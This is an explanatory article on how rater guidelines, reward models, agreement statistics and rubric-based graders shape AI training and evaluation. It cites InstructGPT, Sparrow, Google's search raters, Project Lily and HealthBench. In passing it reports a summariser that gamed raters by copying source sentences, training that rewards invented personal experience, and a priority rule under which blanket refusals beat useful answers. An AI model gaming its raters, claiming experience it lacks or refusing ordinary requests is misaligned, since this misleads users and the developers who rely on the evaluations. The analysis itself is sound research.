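# Rater Instructions and Labelling Guidelines for AI Training and Evaluation Data

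## What are rater guidelines, and how do the labels reach a model?

Rater guidelines are the written instructions that AI developers give to the people who label, compare or score material for an AI system. These raters, also called labellers or annotators, might record which of two chatbot replies is better, or mark a summary as accurate or inaccurate. The guidelines set out what counts as a good answer, how much each kind of fault matters and what to do with unclear cases. Developers use the labels to train models and to measure how good those models are, so the guidelines affect both how a chatbot behaves and how its developer judges it.

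Cox (2026), in *Inside ‘Project Lily’*, reported from leaked documents that hundreds of contractors on an OpenAI project read real ChatGPT conversations and rate the replies. According to IBTimes Australia's *Inside Project Lily*, the rater sees an anonymised excerpt of a conversation and a summary of the user's earlier chats. The rater writes down what the user was trying to do, critiques several versions of the reply and scores them from one to seven. The guideline covers tone in some detail. For example, according to Tom's Hardware's *ChatGPT transcripts are reportedly read by humans to improve responses*, ChatGPT may write "I found some information", but not "as a chef, I like to...", since it has no such experience.

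Suppose a user asks how to fix a sauce that has split. Reply A explains what to do. Reply B gives the same advice but opens with a remark about long years in restaurant kitchens. A rater who follows the guideline might give A a six and B a three. How the developer uses those scores depends on the kind of label it needs.

### Kinds of label

In a demonstration, the rater writes the answer, and the developer trains the model to imitate it. A comparison label records which of two or more answers a rater judged better. A single rating scores one answer, either on a scale or as a yes or no. For a rubric score, the rater checks one answer against a list of requirements, usually marking each as met or not met, and the points add up to a total.

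One team can produce several kinds of label. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI built InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, with about 40 contractors. The contractors wrote demonstrations for the first stage of training. For the next stage, they ranked four to nine answers to the same prompt. A ranking of K answers contains K(K − 1)/2 pairs, so one ranking of nine answers yields 36 comparisons. For the evaluation, the contractors also gave answers an overall rating from one to seven and yes/no flags, such as whether the answer made up facts or gave harmful advice.

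Developers can convert some kinds of label into others, but they lose information when they do. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes a simple way of turning ratings into comparisons by pairing the highest-rated answer with a randomly chosen lower-rated one. The six and the three for the sauce replies would become "A over B", and so would a six and a five. In its early work, Anthropic also had raters mark their preferences on an eight-point scale, from strongly preferring one reply to strongly preferring the other, but reduced each mark to a plain choice before training on it.

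A comparison label also doesn't record whether the better answer is good. Lambert points out that both answers may be wrong, and the rater still picks the less bad one. Comparisons are attractive because people find it much easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good one.

### From a comparison to a reward

Training a model involves far more answers than raters could ever read. Developers therefore use the comparison labels to train a second model, the reward model, which predicts which answers raters prefer. It takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number, the reward. The standard version rests on a formula known as the Bradley-Terry model, which Lambert sets out:

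P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here r(A) and r(B) are the two rewards, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Equal rewards give a probability of 50%. The probability depends only on the difference between the rewards, so adding ten to every reward leaves the predictions the same, and a reward of 4 is meaningful only in comparison with another reward.

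To fit the model, developers adjust it so that it makes the raters' actual choices as probable as possible. For each comparison they compute a penalty, −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)), which is large when the model gives the rejected answer the higher reward, and training drives the average penalty down. Say that 100 raters compare the sauce replies and 73 of them prefer A. Write d for the gap r(A) − r(B). The average penalty is then

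−0.73 log σ(d) − 0.27 log σ(−d)

and it is lowest where σ(d) = 0.73. That gives d = ln(0.73 / 0.27), or about 1.0. In practice hardly any pair gets 100 raters. The reward model has to pick up such proportions from many similar pairs with a label or two each, which is why a rule that covers a whole class of answers matters more than any one rater's verdict.

The developer then trains the chatbot to produce answers with high rewards, usually with a penalty for drifting too far from the original model. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler et al., 2019) gives the ideal end point, where an answer's new probability is proportional to its old probability multiplied by e^(r/β). Here r is the answer's reward and β sets the strength of the penalty. With β at 1, a reward gap of 1.0 multiplies the probability of A relative to B by about 2.7. With a lighter penalty of β = 0.1,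 which the paper uses for one of its summarisation tasks, the factor would be about 22,000, though real training runs can stop well short of the ideal.

If the guideline is rewritten so that personal asides count as warmth, the same 73 raters, working just as carefully, will prefer B. The fitted gap becomes −1.0, and training now pushes the chatbot to invent personal experience, such as years of working in restaurant kitchens. Reversing the preferences in any class of comparisons reverses the reward for that class. No later step would catch this, because the formula has no term for whether the raters' preferences were right.

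A bug in Ziegler and colleagues' code flipped the sign of the reward, and the model learned to produce the sort of text that their instructions had told raters to mark down. The raters had done nothing wrong. Their labels identified bad output well enough that reversing the reward trained the model to write it.

InstructGPT's design included a milder reversal. Helpfulness to the user can conflict with truthfulness or with avoiding harm, for example when someone asks for something dangerous. Ouyang and colleagues put helpfulness first when they collected training labels. In the final evaluation they asked raters to put truthfulness and harmlessness first, because the researchers really cared about these. Equally conscientious raters could therefore prefer a compliant answer over a refusal in training, but the refusal in the evaluation. The researchers acknowledged this conflict and left it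 to future work.

### The same label as a measurement

Evaluation tallies the labels and leaves the model unchanged. For example, Ouyang and colleagues counted comparison labels to find that raters preferred InstructGPT's answers to those of the older GPT-3 model 85% of the time. Researchers outside the companies use a wide mix of labels for evaluation. *Illusions of the Gold Standard* (Mei, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 284 language-technology papers in which people had judged long pieces of machine-written text. Yes/no judgements appeared in 26% of the papers, pairwise comparisons in 22%, agreement-style scales in 22% and numeric scales in 21%.

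Half of those papers used a model judge, an AI model that applies a guideline in place of a human rater. Researchers increasingly use human labels to check such judges, so a fault in the labels carries over into the evaluation of the judge, and then into the scores the judge gives.

### Agreement, and how much of it is luck

Whether for training or for measurement, a label is of little use if the next rater would have given a different one. Reliability is how consistently raters give the same label to the same item. The simplest measure is percentage agreement. Take two raters who each accept or reject the same 100 answers:

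| | Second rater accepts | Second rater rejects |
|---|---|---|
| **First rater accepts** | 80 | 8 |
| **First rater rejects** | 7 | 5 |

They agree on 85 of the 100 answers, so percentage agreement is 85%. The first rater accepts 88 answers and the second accepts 87. If each accepted answers at random at those rates, they would both accept 0.88 × 0.87 = 76.6% of the answers and both reject 0.12 × 0.13 = 1.6%, for a total chance agreement of about 78%.

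Kappa is a measure that subtracts this luck. It takes the agreement beyond chance and divides it by the most there could have been:

κ = (0.85 − 0.7812) / (1 − 0.7812) ≈ 0.31

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means the agreement expected by chance, so these raters are less than a third of the way from chance to perfect agreement. The table shows that of the 20 answers at least one rater rejected, both rejected only five. If the goal is to find bad answers, the 85% agreement rate makes the raters look more reliable than they are.

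A lower percentage of agreement can go with a higher kappa if less agreement is expected by chance. Mei and colleagues measured agreement among their own raters, who read papers and answered set questions about them. On the yes/no questions, the raters agreed 81% of the time, with a kappa of 0.51, which implies expected chance agreement of about 61%. The InstructGPT raters agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. If chance agreement between two answers is 50%, that corresponds to a kappa of about 0.45. Both kappas are higher than the one for 85% agreement in the table.

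Kraus and Kroll (2025), in *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, advise against reporting percentage agreement for this reason. The kappa above is Cohen's kappa, which works for two raters. For larger groups, they recommend Fleiss' kappa if every rater sees every item, and Krippendorff's alpha if not. Only 46% of the papers that Mei and colleagues reviewed reported any measure of agreement.

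### Why agreement is not enough

Kappa corrects the agreement figure for chance, but it can't detect a mistake that raters share. Spurthi Tallam, a software engineer writing in the Hindustan Times in October 2026, gives the example of a public-service chatbot that correctly explains who qualifies for a government scheme but omits the application deadline. One reviewer passes the answer because the eligibility rules are right, while another fails it because a citizen who relied on it would apply too late.

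A manager who dislikes this disagreement can quickly remove it by adding a rule that an answer passes if every statement in it is true. Five raters will now pass the answer. If they apply the rule without mistakes to a batch of good and bad answers, their kappa will be 1. But citizens will still miss the deadline. The rule has damaged validity, which is whether a label measures what it is supposed to measure.

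Kraus and Kroll recount a UCLA study in which researchers sorted television programmes into categories of violence and worked hard to get their raters to agree. The raters did agree, but they put *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category as the action series *Walker, Texas Ranger*, which few viewers would have done.

In an early case from AI training, Ziegler and colleagues trained a model to summarise Reddit posts and news articles. They told raters to penalise inaccuracy and redundancy but did not mention copying. Raters preferred the model's summaries to the human-written reference summaries for 96% of the Reddit posts and 84% of the news articles. The model mostly copied whole sentences from the source, 71% of the time for Reddit and 98% for news. Copying is an easy way to be accurate, and the researchers suspected that some raters had looked mainly for copied text because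 they could do that quickly.

The labels had some value. When the researchers checked 30 summaries of each type, they found 26 and 29 of them accurate, a much better result than for models that paraphrased. But the researchers had wanted a summariser, and they reported a mismatch between the quality they had in mind and what raters actually judged. The evaluation could hardly have revealed this mismatch, since the raters there worked from the same instructions as in training. A count of copied sentences, which involved no raters, revealed it.

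### Who the raters are, and what the public can see

Raters range from crowdworkers, who do small tasks through an online platform, to contractors on longer projects and experts with professional credentials. Among the papers in the *Gold Standard* review that gave any background on their raters, half used people they described as domain experts, 31% used students and 13% used the papers' own authors.

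Industry projects can use far more raters. According to an internal document cited by Cox (2026) in *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, OpenAI's projects can include more than ten thousand contractors. Some come from firms such as Mercor, which says it hires experts for their "expertise and judgement". Other contractors review the raters' work, partly to catch people who let an AI model do the rating. Project Lily reportedly pays more than $50 an hour. Anthropic confirmed to Cox that it also uses human review.

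Not everyone in such a workforce follows the guideline. One contractor, who had trained models for several companies, told Cox about choosing answers at random or deliberately picking the worst one, and doubted that this made much difference among hundreds of other raters. The formula roughly supports the contractor's view. If one rater in ten in the sauce example reverses every choice, A is still preferred, but its share falls from 73% to 68% and the reward gap from 1.0 to about 0.8. A bad rule in the guideline does more harm than a bad rater because it affects the choices of every rater who follows it carefully.

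That would be a reason for outsiders to read the guidelines, but they mostly can't. The public knows about Project Lily only through leaks, including a reviewer's complaint, reported by Tom's Hardware, that the instructions keep changing and often contradict themselves. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) scored 13 AI companies on what they disclose. One of its twelve indicators on how companies acquire data covers the instructions that developers give to people who produce training data. The average score on those twelve indicators was 31%. OpenAI earned one of the twelve points (8%), and IBM earned all of them. xAI, Mistral and Midjourney earned none, including the one for instructions.

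Academic work is somewhat more open, but only about half of the papers that Mei and colleagues examined include the guidelines their raters used. Lambert writes that, as of 2026, no open model has come with both its full human preference data and the methods used to collect it. As an example of rater instructions, the textbook cites the set that OpenAI released for InstructGPT.

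## How does a guideline lead a rater to a verdict on competing answers?

OpenAI's 2022 instructions for InstructGPT are now historical, but they still give the clearest public view of how a guideline takes a rater from two finished answers to a verdict. In the main excerpt, a single page written for the final evaluation of its models, OpenAI defined three qualities, ranked them by priority, allowed an exception and a tie, and ended by telling raters to use their best judgement.

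### Helpful, truthful and harmless

A rater began by working out what the user wanted, which people did not always phrase as an instruction. Ouyang and colleagues explain that a user might ask for a story about a wise frog, paste in two frog stories and expect a third, or type the opening of a story for the model to continue. Raters skipped a prompt if the task was very unclear. They still marked the intent as unclear in 7.9% of the test prompts, and the researchers warned that a rater's reading could differ from what the user had meant.

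The rater then judged whether each answer was helpful, truthful and harmless. OpenAI defined a helpful answer as one that follows the user's intention and helps with the task. A truthful answer contains accurate information and doesn't mislead. A harmless answer doesn't harm people physically, psychologically or socially, or damage property, the environment or the institutions people depend on.

Raters can settle few cases from these definitions alone, so they rely mostly on the examples under them. Under helpfulness, OpenAI told raters that an answer should not invent context. If the user wants a polite reply to an email, the answer shouldn't include an invented claim that the user can't come. But if the user wants an email to Socrates, the answer may include whatever invented details are needed. Under truthfulness, OpenAI gave the example of a user asking why Hillary Clinton went to jail.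 An answer that calls the reasons unclear is bad because it leaves the false premise uncorrected. A rater told only that answers should be "accurate" might have accepted it as suitably cautious.

Helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness also overlap. OpenAI listed bad real-world advice under harmlessness, but bad advice is usually untrue and unhelpful as well. One rater might count a wrong medicine dose against an answer once, while another might count it three times, once under each quality.

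### The trade-off rule

In the final evaluation, OpenAI told raters that truthfulness and harmlessness matter more than helpfulness for most tasks. Applying this order strictly would give absurd results. A reply of "I can't help with that" would beat every useful answer with a small error, because it contains no false statement and seldom hurts anyone.

Under the exception, a rater should prefer the more helpful answer if it is much more helpful, it is only slightly less truthful or harmless, and the task does not seem to belong to a high-stakes domain, such as loan applications, therapy, or medical or legal advice.

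Suppose someone asks how to make hollandaise. A detailed reply gives the quantities, the steps and a way to rescue the sauce if it splits, but gives a whisking time of ten minutes when six would do. A cautious reply is correct throughout, but only names the ingredients and suggests finding a recipe. Suppose instead that a parent asks how much fever medicine to give a child, and how often. The detailed reply covers the amount, how to measure it and what to do if the child spits it out, but puts the doses five hours apart when the label says six. The cautious reply says, correctly, that the dose depends on the child's weight and that the parent should read the label.

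| Question for the rater | Hollandaise | Fever medicine |
|---|---|---|
| Which reply is more truthful and harmless? | Cautious | Cautious |
| Is the detailed reply much more helpful? | Yes | Yes |
| Is it only slightly less truthful or harmless? | Yes | Arguably |
| Is the task outside the high-stakes domains? | Yes | No |
| **Which reply wins?** | **Detailed** | **Cautious** |

A rater without medical training would get stuck on the word "arguably", because an hour's difference looks small and the rater may not know what it does to a child. But anyone can see that the question is medical, and under the condition about stakes, that is enough to decide the case. The rater can therefore reach a safe verdict without the knowledge that a better verdict would need.

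The rule is crude, though. If the detailed reply had the interval right and got only the year the drug went on sale wrong, the rule would still favour a reply that tells the parent nothing useful. Cooking also isn't among OpenAI's examples of high-stakes domains, but someone who preserves vegetables at home and heats the jars for too short a time can get botulism. The list ends in "etc.", which, like "much" and "slightly", leaves the rater with some discretion, and redrafting could not remove all of it.

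The exception works like an exchange rate without numbers. Say that a rater scores the detailed reply 6 for helpfulness and 5 for truthfulness, and the cautious reply 2 and 6. If one point of truthfulness is worth w points of helpfulness, the detailed reply wins when

6 + 5w > 2 + 6w

which means when w is below 4. For hollandaise, a rate below 4 seems reasonable. For a child's medicine most people would want it much higher, and OpenAI's rule in effect makes it infinite, since in a high-stakes domain no gain in helpfulness makes up for a loss of truthfulness.

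OpenAI put helpfulness first when labelling training data, so the detailed reply would have won both cases, including the one with the wrong interval between doses. The researchers justified that order mostly by discussing refusals. Putting harmlessness first would have meant training the model to refuse some requests, but risks differ between applications, and the model might have started refusing innocent requests too. They wanted the developers of each application to be able to set the level of refusal. That is a fair reason to hesitate over harmlessness, but a weaker one for putting helpfulness above truthfulness, because a model can give the right dose without refusing anything.

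### Ties, and guesses about harm

Two answers may be about equally helpful but have different faults, such as a false statement in one and reckless advice in the other. In that case, OpenAI told raters to give the lower rank to the answer more likely to harm the people it would affect most in the real world. If the task didn't make clear which answer that was, raters were to mark a tie.

The rating interface encouraged ties for answers of similar quality, but OpenAI dropped tied pairs before it trained the reward model. If 100 raters split evenly over a pair, the reward model learns to give the two answers about the same reward. But if all 100 mark a tie, the pair is dropped, and only other comparisons determine the gap between the two rewards.

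Earlier in the project, Ouyang and colleagues had asked raters whether an answer was "potentially harmful". They dropped the question because it required too much speculation about how somebody would use the text. A toxic paragraph is harmful if a customer-service chatbot produces it, but a developer could use the same paragraph to train a toxicity filter. Much of the data came from the Playground, a web page where customers tried out the models, so a rater often had no real product to consider.

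The researchers replaced the question with narrower ones, such as whether the answer contained sexual or violent content, denigrated a protected group or would be inappropriate from a customer assistant. A rater can answer most of these from the text alone. The drawback was that many of these problems were rare, so apart from a few categories, such as made-up facts and failure to follow the instruction, the researchers found too few cases to show statistically significant differences between models.

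Asking which answer would do more harm seems to bring back the speculation that the guidelines had just removed. But this question is probably more workable than a yes/no field, because the rater only has to compare two texts and can call a tie when there is no way to choose between them.

For borderline cases, OpenAI also asked raters which answer they would rather receive from a customer assistant who was trying to help them. This question is quick and easy to answer, but it relies on the rater's own preferences, which may differ from the user's. An experienced cook may prefer three lines on hollandaise, while a user who has never separated an egg may need more detail.

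Raters can find a guideline clear and still weigh the same two answers differently. Nineteen of Ouyang and colleagues' raters answered a voluntary survey, and all 19 agreed that it was clear what they were supposed to do. Yet the raters disagreed on more than a quarter of comparisons. It isn't clear that choosing raters more carefully would have helped, because a second group, hired without the screening test, agreed with one another slightly more often, 77.3% of the time. In an earlier project on summaries, even the researchers agreed with one another only 73% of the time.

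### One rule at a time

InstructGPT's raters did the weighing themselves, guided by the priority order. Anthropic gave its early raters much less guidance. DeepMind instead removed much of the weighing from the rater's task for Sparrow, a chatbot it presented in 2022.

DeepMind divided the requirements for good dialogue into plain-language rules and asked raters about each rule separately. Suppose one rule forbids the chatbot from claiming to have a human life. A rater who reads the sauce reply decides only whether it breaks that rule, regardless of whether the advice is good or the tone pleasant. The reply does break the rule, because of the remark about years in restaurant kitchens.

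DeepMind used these labels to train a rule-conditional reward model, which takes the text of a rule and a conversation and estimates whether the chatbot has broken that rule. A label tied to a rule includes the reason for the rater's judgement, while a comparison label records only that the rater preferred the plain sauce reply. DeepMind reported that using separate rules led to more targeted judgements and a more efficient reward model, and that people who tried to make Sparrow break its rules succeeded only 8% of the time.

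That 8% covers only the rules DeepMind had written, and a reply can be rambling, evasive or useless without breaking any of them. DeepMind therefore also had raters say which of several replies they preferred. Any developer who collects both kinds of label must decide how much a broken rule should count against a reply that raters like. This is the exchange rate w again, except that the developer now sets a single value for all conversations. That makes the weighting consistent, but nobody checks whether the breach in a particular case was trivial.

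Asking many separate questions also raises the chance that a rater wrongly marks a reply as breaking a rule. If a rater wrongly reports a breach 2% of the time on each of ten rules, and the mistakes are independent, a reply that breaks no rule has a chance of 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18%, of being marked for at least one breach. Separate questions are also a lot of work, since nine replies and ten rules make 90 questions, whereas an InstructGPT rater could rank nine replies in a single task.

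When Sparrow's raters compared replies that made factual claims, they also saw evidence from a source, which InstructGPT's instructions did not offer. A rater who knows nothing about fever medicine could then notice that the passage gave six hours and the reply five. How much this helped depended on the quality of the passage, and for factual questions the evidence supported Sparrow's reply 78% of the time. Even a supported reply could be false, since the source may be wrong.

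### Two scales for search results

Google has long faced a similar problem with web pages, since an excellent page can still be the wrong answer to a search. In 2023 the company said that about 16,000 contractors rated its search results, according to *Explaining Search Quality Rater Guidelines* (Rijo, 2026). They work from a public manual, the *General Guidelines* (2025), whose current edition is 182 pages long, and they score many results on two separate scales.

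For the Page Quality scale, the rater ignores the search and looks only at the page:

1. The rater works out the page's true purpose. If it is harmful or deceptive, the page gets the lowest rating.
2. The rater checks whether the page is harmful, untrustworthy or spam. If so, it also gets the lowest rating.
3. Otherwise, the rater judges how well the page achieves its purpose, on a scale from Lowest to Highest with half-steps.

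Harm comes first in Google's guidelines, as it did in InstructGPT's final evaluation, but Google allows no exception for a harmful page that is very useful. Google also holds pages to a higher standard on "Your Money or Your Life" topics, such as health and financial security. This resembles OpenAI's high-stakes condition but is more gradual, because the rater considers to what extent a topic falls into the category, not only whether it does.

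For the Needs Met scale, the rater considers the page and the search together and chooses a rating from Fails to Meet to Fully Meets. In one of Google's examples, somebody wants to know how many octaves a guitar has, and the search engine shows the number for a piano, taken from a good page about pianos. The page deserves a Page Quality rating between Medium and High, but the result fails to meet the need. A poor page and a wrong choice of page need different repairs, but with a single score, a Google engineer might see a mediocre number and not know which fault caused it.

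Google's guidelines rely heavily on examples, and the most useful ones are similar cases with different ratings. In one, a user asks which county Monmouth, Illinois, is in, and the page mentions Warren County only in passing while praising the local college. That result is rated Slightly Meets. In another, a user asks how long the film *Oppenheimer* is, and the page quotes one of its actors, who thinks it is almost three hours. That result fails. Both pages contain an answer of sorts, but a reader could rely only on the first. That distinction would be hard to convey in a definition.

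A page's quality can limit its Needs Met rating, so the scales are not fully separate. According to the *General Guidelines*, an untrustworthy page can't be rated Highly Meets, and a scam or a page of gibberish fails however well it matches the search. But if someone is clearly looking for a particular website, that website gets the top Needs Met rating even if its quality is terrible, on the principle that people may search for any site they like.

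If the two fever-medicine replies were search results, Google's raters would fail both. The detailed reply gets the dosing interval wrong, and Google has raters fail a result that gives the wrong phone number for an airline. The cautious reply leaves out the dose, and Google also has raters fail a result that lacks the specific fact the user is looking for. An InstructGPT rater in the final evaluation would have preferred the cautious reply, and the comparison label would not have shown that the parent still had no usable answer.

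If one result has the better page and another better meets the need, ratings on the two scales aren't enough to decide between them. Google also gets verdicts from side-by-side experiments, in which raters compare results with and without a proposed change. It ran 124,942 of these in 2023. Pandu Nayak, then Google's vice president of search, told a court that year that the company also combines ratings of individual results into a single measure of "information satisfaction" from 0 to 100. As Rijo recounts, Nayak estimated that losing Wikipedia would lower the score by about half a point. A fault can therefore be serious for the people who encounter it but barely change the total.

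Google also differs from OpenAI on whose preferences should settle a close call. Google tells its raters to set aside their own opinions and represent the people of their language and region, whereas OpenAI asked raters in borderline cases which answer they would like to receive themselves.

### Intent first, then a score

Reviewers on Project Lily make an overall judgement, but they have to state the user's intent before they rate and critique the replies. One leaked guide that Cox saw describes an excellent reply as one that shows an understanding of the user's intent, gives helpful and accurate assistance, and is clear, natural and "appropriately warm".

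Reviewers often disagree because they understood the request differently, and the summary of intent makes this visible. If one reviewer writes that the user with the split sauce wants to save tonight's dinner, and another that the user wants to know why sauces split, they will give the same reply different scores, each reasonable for the request as that reviewer understood it. In a bare comparison, this would look like a disagreement about quality. The summaries let a senior reviewer see that the two interpreted the request differently. The written critique also helps by showing what a reply lost points for, provided that the reviewer wrote it and not a chatbot.

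But if the summary is wrong, the reviewer marks every reply against the wrong request. The background on the user's earlier chats should make such mistakes rarer, though it also lets a stranger read more about the user's private life.

The reviewer then gives an overall score from one to seven that covers intent, helpfulness, accuracy and style together, using their own judgment of how much each matters. In the hollandaise example, the detailed reply scored 6 for helpfulness and 5 for truthfulness, and the cautious one scored 2 and 6. A reviewer who values a point of truthfulness at two points of helpfulness will put the detailed reply ahead, while one who values it at five will put the cautious reply ahead, even if they agree about every strength and fault. An overall score is quick to give and can reflect things that the rule-writers didn't think of, but the score alone doesn't show how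 the reviewer weighed these qualities.

Lily's definition of an excellent reply includes accuracy, but according to Tom's Hardware the reviewers don't grade factual accuracy beyond flagging obvious mistakes. They look at whether the reply answers the question, and at faults of manner such as flattery, a patronising tone or too many emojis. The detailed fever-medicine reply could do very well here, because its error, five hours instead of six, isn't obvious and the reply is otherwise clear and considerate. Reviewers are supposed to escalate tasks with potential safety concerns, but one who hasn't noticed the error may see no reason to. Tom's Hardware infers that at least one other team checks the facts. If so, this is a sensible division of labour, as long as nobody at OpenAI treats a high Lily score as evidence that the answer was correct.

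The complaint that Lily's instructions changed and contradicted each other comes from one anonymous reviewer, but some of them might be hard to follow together. A reply should be appropriately warm, but ChatGPT mustn't write "I know what that's like", which is how many people would express warmth to somebody in trouble. These demands are in tension but don't contradict each other, since a good reviewer can find replies that satisfy both.

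OpenAI's published instructions from 2022 contain a plainer inconsistency. In a separate set for judging toxic text, OpenAI told raters to score how naturally a text continued on a scale from 0 to 2, but the definitions underneath run from 1 to 7. Further down, a score of 2 means a plausible continuation, although it would be near the bottom of the seven-point scale. Raters could probably guess which scale OpenAI meant, but two raters who guessed differently would enter very different numbers for the same text.

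Frequent guideline changes do the most damage to overall scores. If OpenAI tightens the rule on warmth in August, a five from July no longer means the same as a five from September, and the developer can't tell from the July scores which ones the new rule would have changed. It has to rescore the old replies or accept a mix of standards. With single-rule questions like Sparrow's, the developer can discard the answers about warmth and keep the rest. With two scales, a change to one may leave the other usable. A new priority order, such as InstructGPT's switch between training and evaluation, affects only comparisons in which the more helpful answer was also less truthful or more harmful. A developer can find some of these if the raters also flagged made-up facts and harmful advice, as OpenAI's did.

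## How does a checklist turn an expert's requirements into a score?

A reviewer on Project Lily weighs a reply's faults while reading it. With a rubric, an expert decides in advance what an answer to a particular question should and shouldn't contain, and how many points each criterion is worth. A rater or a model judge then only has to decide whether the answer meets each criterion.

*From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes rubrics by how finely they divide a judgement. A holistic rubric gives one overall score, as on Project Lily. An analytic rubric scores several qualities separately, much as Google does with its two scales. An atomic rubric breaks quality down into yes/no questions. The paper's examples of atomic rubrics include HealthBench, a test of medical chatbots that OpenAI released in 2025. According to the survey *Reasoning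 LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025), OpenAI developed HealthBench with 262 physicians from 60 countries, and it contains 5,000 health conversations.

### From points to a percentage

Each HealthBench criterion is worth between −10 and +10 points. In two examples from *Does the Citation Matter?* (Agnoli, Barna and colleagues, 2026), an answer earns 7 points for stating that antibiotics don't treat viral infections and loses 8 for recommending a double dose of the blood thinner warfarin after a missed one. In the roughly 3,500 conversations the paper used, the median rubric had 12 criteria, and about 30% of all criteria described something to avoid.

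The score is the total for the criteria that the answer meets, divided by the sum of the positive points:

score = points for criteria met / maximum positive points

A physician might write the following rubric for replies to the parent who asks about fever medicine. The detailed reply again puts the doses too close together.

| Criterion | Points | Detailed reply | Cautious reply |
|---|---|---|---|
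| Gives the right amount for the child's weight | +8 | 8 | 0 |
| Explains how to measure it | +4 | 4 | 0 |
| Tells the parent to follow the label | +3 | 0 | 3 |
| Covers what to do if the child spits it out | +3 | 3 | 0 |
| Says when to call a doctor | +2 | 0 | 0 |
| Puts doses closer together than the label allows | −9 | −9 | 0 |
| **Total out of 20** | | **6 (30%)** | **3 (15%)** |

The detailed reply scores higher, although the cautious reply won under InstructGPT's rule for high-stakes questions. Because points are added together, enough useful detail can outweigh a dangerous error. The detailed reply has 15 points before the penalty, so the cautious reply would win only if the penalty were larger than 12, which HealthBench's scale doesn't allow. A physician who wants the error to decide the result has to award fewer points for everything else.

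The penalties don't count towards the maximum, so a perfect answer scores 100% and a harmful one can score below zero. HealthBench averages the scores over all conversations and then limits the result to the range from 0 to 1. *Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) describes open-source grading software that limits each answer's score before averaging. If a model scores 0.9 on one conversation and −0.5 on another, the first method gives 0.2 and the second gives 0.45. The second method counts every negative score as 0, so its average doesn't show how far below zero an answer fell.

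Scores for each type of criterion are often more informative than the total. Agnoli and colleagues graded the AI summaries that Google shows above its search results against HealthBench's rubrics. The summaries earned 38.2% of the available points overall, but 54.2% on criteria about accuracy and only 21.6% on those about completeness. Some of the gap may come from the format, since the summaries averaged 283 words and longer answers have more chances to earn points on the many positive criteria that reward a further piece of advice. For that reason, *InclusionMed* (2026) uses the length-adjusted score from HealthBench Professional, the 2026 successor to HealthBench for questions from clinicians.

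### Who checks the criteria?

HealthBench contains 34 "consensus" criteria that recur across conversations, and many thousands that physicians wrote, each for a single conversation. The single-conversation criteria made up 85% of Agnoli and colleagues' sample. OpenAI's published physician grades cover only the consensus criteria, so physicians have tested those most thoroughly in use.

*JHealthBench-L* (Hisada, Orimo and colleagues, 2026) gives some idea of how reliable HealthBench's rubrics are. The researchers adapted 79 HealthBench conversations for Japan and had two physicians review each adapted rubric. The physicians flagged 67 items, and the researchers traced about a third of these to faults in the English original. In a conversation about severe chest pain, for example, an answer lost 8 points for telling the user what to do when the emergency services arrive. The physician who wrote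 that item had presumably meant to award the points.

OpenAI had also merged criteria from several physicians without always reconciling them. In one conversation, a breastfeeding mother on an antidepressant asked how to feel less groggy. An answer could earn 7 points for suggesting that she skip a dose when tiredness builds up, but lose 10 if it didn't also advise her to consult her psychiatrist. The net loss of 3 points reflects neither physician's opinion. Such faults affected only about 2% of the criteria under review, though the 79 conversations weren't a random sample.

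HealthBench Professional is smaller, with 525 conversations and 1,135 criteria, or about two per conversation. *Are We Grading Properly?* (Dixit and Hosseini, 2026) reports that physicians wrote and vetted the criteria. *Position: Medical AI Neglects Real Treatment Outcomes* (2026) compared them with medical guidelines, using a language model and some manual checks. After setting aside 150 criteria on matters such as formatting, it found a supporting passage for 881 of the remaining 985, or 89%. The guidelines contradicted 28 criteria and did not address another 67. This is a good result for the content of the criteria, but medical guidelines seldom specify how many points a piece of advice deserves.

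*GAPS* (2025), which proposes a competing medical benchmark, criticises HealthBench for having physicians set the weights by hand without a transparent rationale. The weights can greatly affect the score. Ismail, Chen and Merali (2026), in *A Rubric-Based Controlled Comparison of Frontier Language Models*, tested three models on five difficult clinical cases with 184 criteria. The models met 80–90% of the criteria with the lowest weight but only 32–42% of those with the highest. With equal weights, the same answers would have scored considerably higher.

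### How the model judge marks a criterion

OpenAI had its model GPT-4.1 grade the answers because nobody could pay physicians to grade every answer from every new model. GPT-4.1 receives the conversation, the answer and one criterion with its points, and returns a short explanation and a verdict of true or false. According to the grading prompt, which Hisada and colleagues describe, a criterion with several parts counts as met only if the answer satisfies all of them. But if a criterion introduces a list with "such as", "for example" or "including", the answer needn't contain every item.

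Negative criteria, which take points away when an answer has a fault, are easy to misread. If the criterion is "is overly verbose", the judge should return false for a concise answer. A judge that took "true" to mean "good" would return true and wrongly deduct points. OpenAI put worked examples of this in the judge's prompt.

Rao and Callison-Burch likewise have the judge consider each criterion in a separate request, so that one judgment doesn't affect the next. They also let it reply that it cannot assess a criterion, an option that HealthBench's judge doesn't have. Someone then has to decide how to score an unassessed criterion. If the judge couldn't tell whether the cautious fever-medicine reply gave the right amount, and the software skipped that criterion, the maximum would fall from 20 to 12 and the score would rise from 15% to 25%.

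OpenAI compared the labels of its judge, GPT-4.1, with physicians' labels using macro-F1, an agreement measure that weights "met" and "not met" equally and reaches 1 for a perfect match. GPT-4.1 scored 0.709. Agnoli and colleagues repeated the check on 3,000 graded examples and got 0.707, while physicians compared with one another scored 0.681. Agreement between physicians is a modest standard, because they disagreed on 22.5% of the cases that Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) analysed in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*. The check also covers only the 34 consensus criteria, not those written for individual conversations.

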